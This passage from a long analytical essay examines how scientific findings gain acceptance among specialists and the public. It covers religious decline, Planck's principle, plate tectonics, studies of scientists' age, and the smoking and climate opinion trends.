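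Others attribute the decline to religious pluralism. The sociologist Peter Berger argued in the 1960s that people find it harder to take their faith for granted when their neighbours hold different ones. Rodney Stark and Laurence Iannaccone argued the opposite, that competition makes churches work harder and raises attendance. Both sides cited correlations between religious diversity and attendance, until Voas and two colleagues showed in 2002 that the usual way of measuring diversity could produce such correlations mathematically, even if diversity had no effect on attendance.

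Parents may matter more than either. Voas and Alasdair Crockett found in 2005 that two religious parents in Britain had about an even chance of passing on their religion, and one religious parent had about half that chance. Nonreligious parents almost always passed on their lack of religion. These rates explain how decline continues once it has begun, but not why it began or why religious parents so often fail to pass on their religion.

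Governments can change people's religious beliefs quickly. Eastern and western Germany shared much of their religious history until 1945, when the east came under a communist regime that discouraged churchgoing and promoted atheism in schools. In a 2008 survey, about half of eastern Germans said they did not believe in God, compared with a tenth of western Germans. Four decades of division produced a larger gap than any scientific discovery is known to have caused.

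### The case for ideas

Intellectual change may weaken religious belief even among people who are unaware of it. A villager who calls a doctor instead of making a pilgrimage may know no physiology, but somebody had to discover that the doctor's treatment works. Stolz similarly told Anguelova in an interview that people once turned to religion about illness and the origin of the world, and now have medicine and physics. On this view, material security is partly a product of science, so explanations of religious decline based on security and on intellectual change overlap.

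Many Americans without a religion also give intellectual reasons for having none. In a 2018 Pew survey, 60% of them said that questioning religious teachings was a very important reason, compared with 49% for objections to churches' political and social positions. Ecklund's finding about upbringing doesn't rule out the influence of ideas either, since the parents of unreligious scientists may have had intellectual reasons of their own.

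In 2014 the economist Daniel Hungerman provided better evidence of cause and effect by comparing Canadians whose provinces had raised the school-leaving age with those whose provinces had not yet done so. An extra year of school made people about four percentage points more likely to have no religion as adults. But longer schooling also changes incomes, friends and where people live, so this does not prove that what they read made them lose their faith.

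### What the timing can decide

Religious belief did not always fall soon after a discovery became known. American theologians were arguing about Wellhausen by the 1880s, but as late as 1990 fewer than one in ten Americans had no religion. Decline could also begin before the discoveries. The historian Michel Vovelle found that in Provence, requests for masses in people's wills fell steeply in the decades before 1789, long before Strauss or Darwin wrote.

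Taken literally, Voas's 200-year curve puts the start of the decline among Czechs born around 1780 and Greeks born around 1920. The findings of biblical criticism were much the same for both countries, so something else must account for most of the difference. It is also hard to explain the decline by the sexual revolution or the post-war welfare state alone. In nearly all of Voas's countries, people born in the 1930s were already less religious than those born before 1920, so those changes would have had to affect people well into adulthood.

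Comparing dates cannot rule out a slow contribution from ideas to the decline of religious belief. Biblical criticism, geology and evolution reached the public during the same century as factories, railways, compulsory schools and civil marriage, and all of them could have weakened religion over several generations. Surveys of current beliefs don't help much either. Pew Research Center's *Religious Belief and National Belonging in Central and Eastern Europe* found that people without a religion were more likely to accept evolution, but they may have left religion before they accepted evolution.

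Experiments and reforms that change one influence at a time are more informative. Arold's study of American school standards found that teaching evolution greatly increased acceptance of it without making pupils less religious as adults. Hungerman found that an extra year of school did make people less religious. The two results are compatible if longer schooling weakens religion mainly through something other than the discoveries it teaches. But Arold's pupils were still young adults when pollsters questioned them, so his study could not show whether they would raise their own children in a religion.

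## Whether people changed their minds or were replaced

In most of Europe, religion has declined because each generation has been less religious than the one before. According to Planck's principle, science changes in much the same way, with new truths being accepted because their opponents die. Researchers have tested the principle on several episodes, and most of the results go against it.

### Planck's dispute and the oxygen theory

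In *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988), the sociologist Peter Messeri re-examined Planck's own dispute about heat. Using Planck's memoir, he calculated that Planck's view was generally accepted little more than ten years after his first failed attempts to interest other physicists. If a scientific career lasts about 40 years, only a quarter of physicists would have left the profession in that time. Most of those who came to agree with Planck must already have been working when he began, though some had probably never held a firm view.

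Age did not divide the two sides either. Wilhelm Ostwald, one of Planck's main opponents, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work did most to persuade physicists, was fourteen years older. Ostwald also rejected the existence of atoms for many years, but new experiments changed his mind in his fifties. Ernst Mach, twenty years older than Planck, seems never to have accepted atoms.

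Until the late eighteenth century, most chemists believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. In the 1770s Antoine Lavoisier argued that they instead combine with a gas in the air, which he named oxygen. H. Gilman McCann, another sociologist whose results Messeri discusses, studied scientific papers from 1760 to 1795 and found that younger authors were more likely to use the oxygen theory. But the earliest converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men who knew Lavoisier well. Younger chemists took the lead in adopting the theory only after 1785, when it was already gaining acceptance.

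McCann also found that British scientists were getting older on average during these years, while French scientists were getting younger. He thought this slowed acceptance in Britain among scientists of every age. Joseph Priestley, who had isolated oxygen himself, defended phlogiston until his death in 1804, and people often cite stubborn old men like him in support of Planck. Messeri agreed that the last defenders of a theory are usually elderly, but he found very few documented cases in which an ageing elite had held up a whole field.

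### Why geologists rejected continental drift

The dispute over continental drift had little to do with religion, so it gives some idea of how specialists behave when their churches and neighbours don't mind what they conclude. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single mass. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the same sequence of rocks and many of the same older fossils appear on both sides of the ocean. Glaciers had left debris of the same age in South Africa, Brazil, India and Australia, from a time when the northern continents were warm. If the continents had always been where they are now, an ice sheet must have covered much of the southern hemisphere and reached into India.

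Other geologists explained the fossils by supposing that land bridges once crossed the oceans and later sank. Wegener objected that continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on denser material, so a large piece of continent could not sink.

Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, rejects the common textbook explanation that geologists did not accept Wegener's theory because he had no workable mechanism. By the end of the 1920s Arthur Holmes, the geologist who had dated rocks with uranium, had proposed a better mechanism. Radioactive heat would drive slow currents in the mantle, the thick layer beneath the crust, and these would carry the continents along. Many geologists read and cited him, but the opposition did not weaken.

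*Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* reviews the work of the philosopher Rachel Laudan, who thought geophysicists had a more serious objection to continental drift than the lack of a known mechanism. They believed that the Earth's interior was solid, which seemed to rule out any mechanism. Yet when earth scientists accepted drift in the 1960s, they still did not know what force moved the continents, so a complete mechanism was not essential if the other evidence was good enough.

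American geologists were the most hostile to continental drift, and Oreskes gives three reasons. They believed that a good scientist weighs several hypotheses against the evidence, and they thought Wegener had started with his theory and then looked for support. American surveyors had successfully predicted small variations in gravity by assuming that the crust balances at a uniform depth, which drift seemed to contradict. Geologists also used present conditions to interpret the past, and if tropical fossils need not indicate a tropical latitude, many of their inferences were in doubt. Some thought that without this method they would have no answer to anyone who claimed that God had made the Earth and its fossils in seven days. Religion therefore had at least an indirect influence, through a habit that geologists had formed in earlier disputes.

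Geography probably mattered too. According to NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, few North American geologists studied the southern hemisphere, so they did not face the problems that continental drift solved. At a symposium in 1928, R. T. Chamberlin of Chicago complained that believing Wegener meant forgetting everything geologists had learned in 70 years. In 1933 two of his colleagues, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, proposed that narrow strips of land like Panama had once linked the continents. Their only evidence for these strips was the fossils they wanted to explain, but most American geologists were satisfied.

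### How quickly earth scientists changed their minds

Lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools. In the 1950s Keith Runcorn, a British geophysicist, used old rocks to trace how the magnetic pole had moved, and at first he assumed the continents had stayed in place. But European and North American rocks gave different paths for the pole, which matched only if the continents had once been joined, so Runcorn changed his mind. Most geologists did not follow him, because they knew little about rock magnetism and the argument depended on a long chain of assumptions.

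The evidence from the sea floor was simpler. In 1960 Harry Hess of Princeton suggested that new crust forms along mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards on both sides. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews realised in 1963 that the spreading crust should record these reversals as magnetic stripes, with those on one side of a ridge mirroring those on the other. In April 1966 Walter Pitman showed American geophysicists a magnetic profile from the South Pacific with almost perfect symmetry. That November Lynn Sykes reported that during earthquakes along fractures in the sea floor, the crust slipped in the direction the theory predicted.

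The historian Ursula Marvin dated the change among American scientists to the following winter. The physicist James Trefil says that earth scientists as a whole took less than five years. Xavier Le Pichon, a French geophysicist who took part, dates the change to between 1960 and 1968 in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019). Le Pichon had just finished a thesis arguing against sea-floor spreading when he saw Pitman's profile. Two years later he published one of the first worldwide calculations of how the plates move.

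Replacement cannot explain how quickly earth scientists accepted plate tectonics. With 40-year careers, about an eighth of a profession leaves in five years. Even if everyone who left had rejected the theory and every newcomer accepted it, acceptance would have risen by only 12 or 13 percentage points. Newcomers counted for somewhat more because earth science was growing in the 1960s. But the great majority of earth scientists had accepted the theory by the early 1970s, so most of them must have changed their minds. Some never did, including Harold Jeffreys, perhaps the most distinguished geophysicist in Britain, who died in 1989.

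Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, objects to histories in which evidence alone settles the matter. He describes two rival ways of thinking about the Earth, one favouring fixed continents and the other moving ones, and traces them back several centuries. In 1596 the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius suggested that earthquakes and floods tore America away from Europe and Africa. This long history helps to explain why Wegener met the same resistance as his predecessors, but it explains less well why the resistance collapsed a few years after the sea-floor measurements.

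### Why older scientists moved first

Messeri wanted to know which earth scientists changed their minds first. He chose 96 North Americans doing relevant research in the 1960s and used their publications to find the year each began working on the assumption that continents move. He then compared how long they had been in the profession.

Older scientists were at first more likely to accept the new theory, contrary to Planck's principle, which predicts that the young would lead. Scientists who had adopted it by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not, and for those who adopted it in 1964 the difference was 23 years. From 1966, as opinion turned, the gap narrowed and then reversed, with later converts tending to be younger than the remaining opponents.

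Messeri explained the reversal by professional risk. While most specialists consider a theory disreputable, a young scientist who supports it can lose a job or a grant, whereas a senior scientist with a secure post and an established reputation has less to lose by being wrong. Once the theory is respectable, supporting it carries little risk, and younger scientists adopt it faster, presumably because they are less committed to the old one. The chemists fit this account too, since Lavoisier's first allies were middle-aged and the young became prominent later. It may also help explain why age made so little difference among most of Darwin's converts in the 1860s, although the last opponents were older.

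The early figures are based on few people, since hardly anyone in the sample had changed sides before 1966. Hess and J. Tuzo Wilson, the Canadian who predicted the movement that Sykes confirmed, were both in their fifties when they published their main ideas. Vine was a graduate student in 1963, but he was British and so outside Messeri's sample. Messeri also measured what scientists published, which may differ from what they believed. Some young geologists may have been convinced by 1963 but waited until it was safe to write about it. That would strengthen his point about risk, but it would also mean that the young were slower to support the theory in print and not necessarily slower to believe it.

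If Messeri is right, an early wave of retirements would not have helped the new theory. Forcing out the senior earth scientists in 1964 would have removed many of its opponents, but also most of the few North Americans willing to defend it in print.

### What happened when eminent scientists died

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, took Planck more literally and studied what happened after eminent scientists died. They started with 12,935 eminent life scientists in the United States, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or honours. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61.

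A simple comparison of each field before and after the death would mislead, because subfields grow and decline anyway. Azoulay and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that compares keywords, titles and abstracts to find the papers closest to each star's recent work, and treated each cluster as a subfield. This gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. They matched these with 31,142 subfields whose stars were still alive, choosing stars of similar age who had published equally well-cited papers in the same journals and years. In simplified form, their model is

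papers per year = exp(β × star has died + subfield effect + subfield-age effect + year effect)

where β captures the change after a death compared with the change in the matched subfields over the same period. A β of -0.232, the estimate for the star's former co-authors, means that their output in the subfield fell by 20.7%, since exp(-0.232) is about 0.793. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. These changes grew over time, and after five years the outsiders' gain made up for the whole of the co-authors' loss.

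The outsiders' papers were unusually good, judged by their eventual citations. Their output of papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while their output of little-cited papers hardly changed. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere and seldom cited the star.

Azoulay and colleagues say that their results "lend credence" to Planck's remark, but they tested something different from what he claimed. They did not measure what anyone believed, and they found no sign that the newcomers had overturned the stars' conclusions. Most of the newcomers were established scientists who moved in from other subfields and published less in those subfields as a result, rather than a younger generation that had grown up with a new truth. The effect also came mostly from stars who died relatively young. If the obstacle had been the stubbornness of old age,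 the deaths of the oldest stars should have made the most difference.

A better explanation is that eminent scientists keep outsiders away, often without trying to. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that award government research grants, and only three had edited journals, so few could have blocked rivals directly. Outsiders moved in mainly when the star had been especially famous or well funded, which suggests they had not wanted to compete with such a person. The star's collaborators may also have kept outsiders away. In subfields where more of these collaborators sat on grant panels, Azoulay and colleagues found no increase in outsiders' work, although that estimate is imprecise and other differences between the subfields could explain it.

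Gatekeeping can delay a discovery even when most specialists would accept it if they saw the evidence. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, explained the magnetic stripes at about the same time as Vine and Matthews, but two journals rejected his paper. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that such obstruction matters more in ordinary research than in revolutions, because scientists have a lot to lose by ignoring a major new theory once the evidence for it is strong. They studied only the life sciences, where researchers work in many small groups, and they warn against applying their results to fields organised differently.

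### Age and "disruptive" research

In a much larger study, published in *Science* in May 2026, Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans analysed the careers of 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. Their main result was that older scientists are better at linking existing ideas in new ways but less likely to replace old ideas with new ones (summarised in Steimer 2026, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*).

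Scientists also cite older papers as their careers go on, about a month older for each year. According to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, the paper a scientist cites most often over a lifetime typically appeared two years before the scientist's own first publication. This fits Planck's view that people remain attached to what they learned when young.

The claim about replacing old ideas depends on the disruption index. For any paper, the index is

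D = (a - b)/(a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. If later authors stop citing the older work, the index rises towards 1, and the paper counts as having displaced what came before. Among scientists with careers of 40 years or more, Cui's team found that the chance of producing a paper in the top tenth on this scale fell steadily with career age in every field.

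A month later Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, argued that the index measures little besides citation habits. A paper with only three citations, too few to suggest a revolution, can score 0.33 if two of the later papers cite it without its references and the third cites both. The results for countries are even harder to believe. Using the original study's data for 2010, they found that 57.5% of papers from Iraq and 56% from Nigeria had positive scores, compared with 26.9% from China. Scientists in all three countries had been publishing for about five years on average, so their age cannot explain the difference.

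Cui's team also compared the United States, which ended mandatory retirement for professors in 1994, with Britain, and reported that the change led American scientists to cite older work. Larrègue and Gingras dispute this too. The difference between the countries was clear in only two of the years studied, and it was about 0.3 years. References had been getting older in both countries since long before 1994, and in a different database the two countries are almost identical. France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, yet they do not score higher than the United States on the index.

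These criticisms seriously weaken the claim about disruption. They are less of a problem for the finding that scientists cite older papers as they age, which does not depend on the index. But a scientist can accept a new theory and still cite a favourite old paper, so neither measure shows who has changed their mind.

An earlier version of the work, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), came closer to testing that. It used a language-processing program to sort 236 million citations into supportive and critical ones. Older scientists made critical citations more often, and aimed them disproportionately at younger authors. However, the program counted any citation that compared or contrasted two results as critical, which is a broad definition. The study also could not establish why the pattern occurs.

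Even researchers who trust the disruption index find that age affects some scientists much less than others. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) measured how often scientists move into new fields. Those who moved most were about as likely to write highly disruptive papers late in their careers as those who moved least were at the beginning of theirs. Perhaps scientists' ideas age partly because they spend many years on one subject. But people who like to change fields may be unusual in other ways. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) also questions whether the index measures ideas that change a field.

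### Separating conversion from replacement in the public

Members of the public rarely face decisive evidence in the way that the geophysicists did in 1966, and it seldom matters to their work whether they accept it. Replacement could therefore matter more for them. Suppose that the adult population stays the same size, and that each year a share r of adults die and the same number come of age. The change in acceptance over the year is then

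Δp = r(e - d) + (1 - r)c

where e is the share of new adults who accept the finding, d is the share who accepted it among those who died, and c is the net change in acceptance among everyone else. The first term is replacement and the second is conversion.

Suppose that 2% of adults are replaced each year, that acceptance of a finding is 40 percentage points higher among new adults than among those who die, and that nobody changes their mind. Acceptance rises by 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 points a year, so a 20-point rise takes 25 years. If acceptance among the remaining adults also rises by half a point a year, the total is about 1.3 points a year, and the same rise takes between 15 and 16 years.

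The real pace of replacement is usually slower than in this example. At 1.2% a year, roughly the American death rate, a 40-point gap would need about 42 years to raise acceptance by 20 points. The gap would also have to last that long, but it tends to shrink as people who accept the finding grow old. Even if every new adult accepted the finding and nobody who died did, replacement at this pace would take 67 years to raise acceptance from 10% to 90%.

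The formula can also be used to calculate how large the gap between new adults and those who died would have to be for replacement to explain all of an observed change. This gap equals the change divided by the share of adults replaced. The table shows it for three American trends from the previous two sections, assuming that 1.2% of adults are replaced each year.

| Trend among American adults | Rise | Years | Adults replaced | Gap necessary without conversion |
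|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept evolution, Jon Miller's series | 14 points | about 10 | 12% | 117 points |
| Accept evolution, Gallup, 2008–2019 | 5 points | 11 | 13% | 38 points |
| Have no religion, 2007 to 2023–24 | 13 points | 16.5 | 20% | 66 points |

Replacement alone cannot explain the rise in Miller's series, because young adults would have to be 117 points more likely to accept evolution than the people who died, which is impossible. Immigration and population growth make the real turnover somewhat faster, but even at 2% a year the gap would have to be 70 points. With a 20-point gap, replacement would account for only 2.4 points of Miller's 14-point rise, but about half of Gallup's smaller one. The two series therefore point to different numbers of Americans changing their minds, as well as different rises in acceptance.

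Generational replacement does not always make the newer view more common. The share of Americans who chose Gallup's creationist answer was almost the same in 2012 as in 1982, although roughly 30% of the adult population had been replaced. Either the new adults were about as likely to be creationists as the people who died, or enough older people had become creationists to offset the lower share among new adults.

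The 28-point gap on religion between the oldest and youngest adults in Pew's 2025 surveys allows a rough estimate. A gap of that size would have let generational replacement raise the share of Americans with no religion by 5 to 6 points from 2007 to 2023–24. The other 7 or 8 points, more than half of the total, must have come mostly from adults who gave up their religion. The gap was probably smaller in 2007, in which case replacement contributed even less. The decline of religion in America during this period therefore came largely from people changing their minds, whereas Europe's long decline has come mostly from replacement.

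The formula gives only net conversion. A five-point rise among the remaining adults could mean that 5% changed their minds, or that 15% moved one way and 10% the other. Telling these apart requires questioning the same people repeatedly, as Miller's group did with members of Generation X. Between their early thirties and late forties, the shares who called evolution definitely true or definitely false barely changed. Those years roughly coincide with the 14-point rise in Miller's national series, which would have required far more conversion among American adults. Many of those who were less certain may have moved from thinking evolution probably false to thinking it probably true. If not, either Generation X was unusually settled in its views or the national series overstates the rise.

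## How long each case took and what set the pace

The table below gives the dates for the four discoveries. It lists Darwin's two claims and the antiquity of humankind separately and adds continental drift for comparison. The brackets show the years since the proposal, then the years since the decisive evidence.

| Finding | Proposal | Decisive evidence | Most specialists accept it | A main institution permits it | Public belief |
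|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth moves | 1543 | 1687, Newton's physics | 1650–1700 (107–157; 13 at most) | 1822, Catholic Church (279; 135) | 72% of Americans answer correctly (2018) |
| The Earth is very old | 1778 | 1815, order of fossils | 1820s (42–51; 5–14) | 1909, Catholic Church (131; 94) | 75% of Americans say billions of years (2021) |
| People lived alongside extinct animals | 1797 | 1858, Brixham cave | 1859–63 (62–66; 1–5) | No clear date | No comparable poll |
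| Common descent | 1859 | 1859, *Origin of Species* | 1869–74 (10–15; 10–15) | 1950, Catholic Church (91; 91) | Median of 74% in 20 places (2019–20) |
| Natural selection | 1859 | 1930, mathematical genetics | 1940s (80–90; 10–20) | No separate date | 33% of Americans say humans evolved without God (2023–24) |
| The Pentateuch has several sources | 1753 | 1878, Wellhausen | About 1893 (140; 15) | 1943, Catholic Church (190; 65) | 20% of Americans read the Bible literally (2022) |
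| Continents move | 1912 | 1966, sea-floor magnetism | 1967–70 (55–58; 1–4) | No large institution objected | About 80% of Americans agree |

Historians disagree most about how long the moving Earth took to gain acceptance. Earth Magazine dates wide scientific acceptance to the mid-1600s, whereas Barker (2024), in *The Persistence of Tychonism*, argues that Tycho's system lasted into the eighteenth century. Lars Tammelin, professor of mathematics at the Lutheran university of Turku in Finland, had endorsed it by 1707. Barker's examples show that the system survived, but not that most astronomers accepted it.

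The starting dates are also debatable. Copernicus had circulated a short account of his theory by 1514, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and counting from then would add 29 years to the lag. Astronomers took 40 to 90 years to accept the theory after the decisive evidence if that was the phases of Venus in 1610, but most accepted it decades beforehand if it was Bradley's measurements of starlight in 1729.

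The ten years for common descent come from Hull's sample of British scientists. Arold quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr, who thought that after fifteen years "hardly a qualified biologist was left" who rejected evolution. Counting from Lamarck's theory of 1809 would give 60 to 65 years. The 140 years for the Pentateuch are misleading, because by the early 1800s many German theologians had accepted that it had several sources. The 140-year count ends with Wellhausen's account of the order of those sources.

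### Specialists, institutions and publics

In every row, most specialists had accepted the finding within about 20 years of the decisive evidence, and often within ten. This is partly true by definition, since specialists decide which evidence counts as decisive. The moving Earth is the exception, because most astronomers had probably accepted it before Newton published.

The Catholic Church took 65 to 135 years to accept a discovery after the decisive evidence. It fills most of the institutional column because it issues dated rulings. Other institutions often moved sooner. Clergymen were teaching an old Earth at Oxford and Cambridge in the 1820s, about a decade after Smith's fossil map. Even in Rome, authors could present the Earth's motion as a hypothesis. The Vatican Observatory's *Giuseppe Settele and the final annulment of the decree of 1616* quotes the astronomer Juan Casanovas, who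 thinks Settele would have had no trouble in 1820 if he had merely supposed in his textbook that the Earth moves.

None of the public polls in the table reaches nine tenths acceptance. Arold cites figures showing that 98% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, but only 65% of the American public, accepted that humans had evolved. Most people who get the Earth's motion wrong seem not to know the answer, while many who reject evolution know what biologists think. Among conservative Protestants, acceptance of the Earth's great age fell after 1961.

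### Smoking and lung cancer

The modern findings that smoking causes lung cancer and that burning fossil fuels warms the climate help to separate the effect of a worldview from that of group identity (the sense of belonging to a party, church or similar group). Neither finding contradicts widespread beliefs about human origins or the authority of the Bible, but the climate finding has come to divide Americans by party.

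In 1950 a British and an American team each published a study linking smoking to lung cancer. Duch, Tedin and Williams report in *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (2018) that 82% of Americans in January 1954, and 90% that June, had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only about 40% thought that it did.

In Gallup's series, the share who called smoking a cause of lung cancer then rose for more than 30 years, from 41% in January 1954 to 50% in 1960, 70% in 1969, 81% in 1977 and 94% in 1990. Duch and colleagues give 67% for 1969, apparently because they include people who gave no answer in the total. Blizzard, in *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*, gives 64% for that year without explaining the difference.

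The rise roughly fits a logistic curve. Between 1954 and 1990, ln(p/(1 - p)) rose from -0.36 to 2.75, so the growth rate k was about 0.085 per year. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% takes a little over 50 years.

Most of the change must have come from people changing their minds. Even using the lowest figure for 1969, belief rose 14 percentage points in nine years. If 1.2% of adults are replaced each year, replacement alone could explain this rise only if belief were 130 points higher among new adults than among those who died, which is impossible. Baby boomers coming of age made turnover faster, but even at 2% a year the gap would have to be 78 points.

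Official endorsement may have helped. Belief rose from 53% in July 1963 to 62% in March 1964, shortly after a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. But earlier readings had varied between 44% and 55% with no clear trend, so some of the rise could be noise.

Many Americans had a personal reason to resist the finding, since more than four in ten adults smoked in 1954. Tobacco companies also disputed the evidence for decades. Even so, nearly all Americans accepted the finding within 40 years of the first strong studies. Smoking habits changed more slowly than beliefs. In 1972, 70% of Americans believed that smoking caused lung cancer, but 43% still smoked, almost the same share as in 1954.

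### Climate change

Almost all climate scientists say that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) reports that 48% of American adults agreed in a March 2026 survey. Another 22% blamed natural patterns, 12% saw no solid evidence of warming, and 17% were unsure. The share who blamed human activity has stayed between 45% and 53% since 2016.

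Other pollsters get higher figures. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, reports that in April 2026, 59% of respondents thought warming was mostly human-caused and 27% thought it was mostly natural. Gallup's figures are 64% and 33%, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high*.

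The results of these surveys are closer than they appear. Among people who chose one of the two causes, the share who blamed humans was 69% in Pew's survey, 69% in the Yale and George Mason survey and 66% in Gallup's. The headline figures differ mainly because the share of people who chose neither cause varied between surveys.

Party makes a much larger difference. In Pew's survey, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans blamed human activity, and the gap has been at least 46 points in every survey since 2016. Among Democrats, the share rises with education, from 63% of those who went no further than high school to 90% of those with a postgraduate degree. Among Republicans, it is about a fifth at every level of education, but 48% of those with a postgraduate degree blame natural patterns, compared with 29% of those who stopped at high school. Education may help people learn which answer their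 own party prefers.

In the early 2000s, most Republicans told Gallup that human activity was the main cause of warming, but only 28% say so now. Over that period, the scientific case grew stronger and no major religious doctrine about the climate changed, but the political parties moved apart on climate policy. Political identity is therefore a likely explanation for the decline.

About four in ten Republicans under 30 blame human activity for climate change, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over. Younger people replaced 12% of adults in a decade, so this gap of about 32 points should have raised acceptance among Republicans by nearly 4 points, but Pew Research Center found no change. Some Republicans may have turned against the finding as others joined the electorate, or people who accept it may have left the party.

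### Weighing the explanations

The strength of the evidence best explains when specialists accepted a finding. For the public, schools and group identity seem to matter more. But the cases differ in many ways, so comparing any two can support an explanation but not prove it.

The strongest case for the importance of evidence comes from comparing common descent and natural selection, because Darwin presented both in the same book. Biologists accepted common descent decades earlier than natural selection, which lacked a sound theory of inheritance. But natural selection was also the bleaker idea, so the lack of evidence may not fully explain the delay.

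The public's response to continental drift and climate change counts against this explanation. Physics Today's *Plate tectonics "holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change"* (2013) describes the historian Naomi Oreskes's argument that scientists came to agree on both in much the same way, as separate lines of research slowly converged. Yet far more Americans accept that the continents move than that humans are warming the climate.

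Even specialists sometimes accept a theory before there is much evidence for it. Brush (1999) found in *Why was Relativity Accepted?* that a few leading scientists first adopted Einstein's special theory of relativity because they liked its mathematics. Copernicus's earliest followers also had little new evidence.

Practical use is a weaker predictor of how quickly people accepted a discovery. Half of Americans accepted the link between smoking and lung cancer within about ten years, perhaps because it could save their lives, while a majority did not accept human evolution until 2016. But evolution also raised religious objections, and two other cases contradict this pattern. Astronomers had useful tables based on Copernicus's models by 1551 but took another century or more to accept that the Earth moves. Geologists accepted human antiquity within five years of the Brixham dig, although it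 had little practical use.

People could also use a theory's results indefinitely without accepting it. Maria Cunitz, a German astronomer, published a simplified method for using Kepler's tables in 1650. Barker shows from Cunitz's own description that she combined Kepler's mathematics with Tycho's arrangement. In her system, the planets moved around the Sun, and the Sun moved around the Earth on an ellipse. Historians have nevertheless often credited her with helping to spread the Sun-centred system.

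A compromise position could speed up acceptance or delay it. British clergymen who studied geology could accept an old Earth in the 1820s because the gap reading left Genesis intact. Biblical criticism at first offered no similar compromise, and educated Anglican clergy took about 30 years to accept it after *Essays and Reviews*. Compromise had the opposite effect in astronomy, where Tycho's system let astronomers keep the Earth still for more than a century. Geologists had no similar halfway position on human antiquity and accepted it quickly. The compromises probably had different effects because the gap reading conceded that the Earth was old, whereas Tycho's system denied that it moved.

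Control of schools and print mattered most where the authorities were strict. Dutch professors could keep teaching Copernicus's theory after 1656, but Jorge Juan's open defence of it did not appear in Spain until 1774. Rome's ban applied to the Jesuits of Lisbon and not to the Lutherans of Turku, yet professors in both places taught versions of Tycho's system, which counts against this explanation. Barker concludes that religious pressure did not generally hold such people back, and that they preferred Tycho's system because it suited their beliefs.

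Barker's own evidence from Turku leaves some doubt about this. Several professors there compared the rival systems without saying plainly which was true. One of them, Magnus Steen, described a whirlpool carrying the planets around the Sun, which is incompatible with Tycho's system. A university run by strict Lutherans may not have needed a formal ban.

Schools can also change public belief within a generation. Arold estimates that full coverage of evolution would persuade 79% of the people who would otherwise not accept it, although the margin of error is wide. Authorities can use the same power to promote false theories, as Stalin's government did when it backed Trofim Lysenko, an agricultural adviser who rejected genetics. Some historians blame his theories for prolonging Soviet food shortages.

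Comparing smoking with climate change gives the best evidence that group identity affects how quickly the public accepts a discovery. Both had strong scientific support and opponents in industry, but only climate change divided the parties so sharply, and public acceptance stalled only on climate change. The comparison isn't perfect, because smokers who accept the evidence can protect themselves by quitting, while one person's view of the climate has almost no effect on it. The Earth's motion and age suggest that identity isn't the whole explanation. Some conservative churches still contest the Earth's age, but none of any size contests its motion, so if identity explained everything, the difference between the two in the 2021 Carsey survey should have been larger than eight points.

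### Whether acceptance has sped up since 1543

Mass media shortened the time people took to hear of a discovery much more than the time they took to accept it. English readers waited 33 years for Digges's translation of parts of Copernicus's book, whereas by 1954, within four years of the 1950 studies, more than 80% of Americans had heard the claim that linked smoking to lung cancer. But fewer than half of those who had heard it can have believed it.

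The only obvious drop in how long specialists took came after the case of the moving Earth. Since then, the time from proposal to majority acceptance has varied without a steady trend. *On theory and consensus in science* (Oxford University Press, 2017) dates the consensus on quantum theory to 1928, 28 years after Planck's first step but only about three after Heisenberg's version of the full theory.

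The Catholic Church's lag fell from 135 years for the moving Earth to 65 for the sources of the Pentateuch, counting from the decisive evidence. The trend disappears if we count from the proposals, because the Pentateuch took 190 years. The shorter lag also may not mean that the Church considered later findings faster. Its last three rulings all came between 1909 and 1950. If it became more open to modern scholarship in general during those decades, the lag would be shorter for any finding whose evidence came later, even if the Church took no less time to consider it.

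Recent lags also look short because slow cases are not yet complete. An idea from 1960 that takes specialists 90 years to accept, as natural selection may have, cannot appear in the table until 2050. A fair comparison would also include proposals that specialists rightly rejected, since specialists may accept true ideas faster only because they have become less careful.

The specialists and institutions in the table are almost all European or North American. For comparison, *The Scientific Revolution* (2014) blames a ban on printing in the Arabic script for keeping the new science out of the Ottoman Empire until late in the eighteenth century. The region did not lack mathematical skill, since Copernicus used devices that astronomers at Maragha in Iran and elsewhere had developed centuries earlier. But some historians doubt that there was ever a general ban, and a press in Istanbul was printing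 books in Turkish by 1729. Ottoman and European schools, courts and religious institutions also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much printing alone sped up acceptance elsewhere.

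## What happens if several such discoveries arrive within a decade

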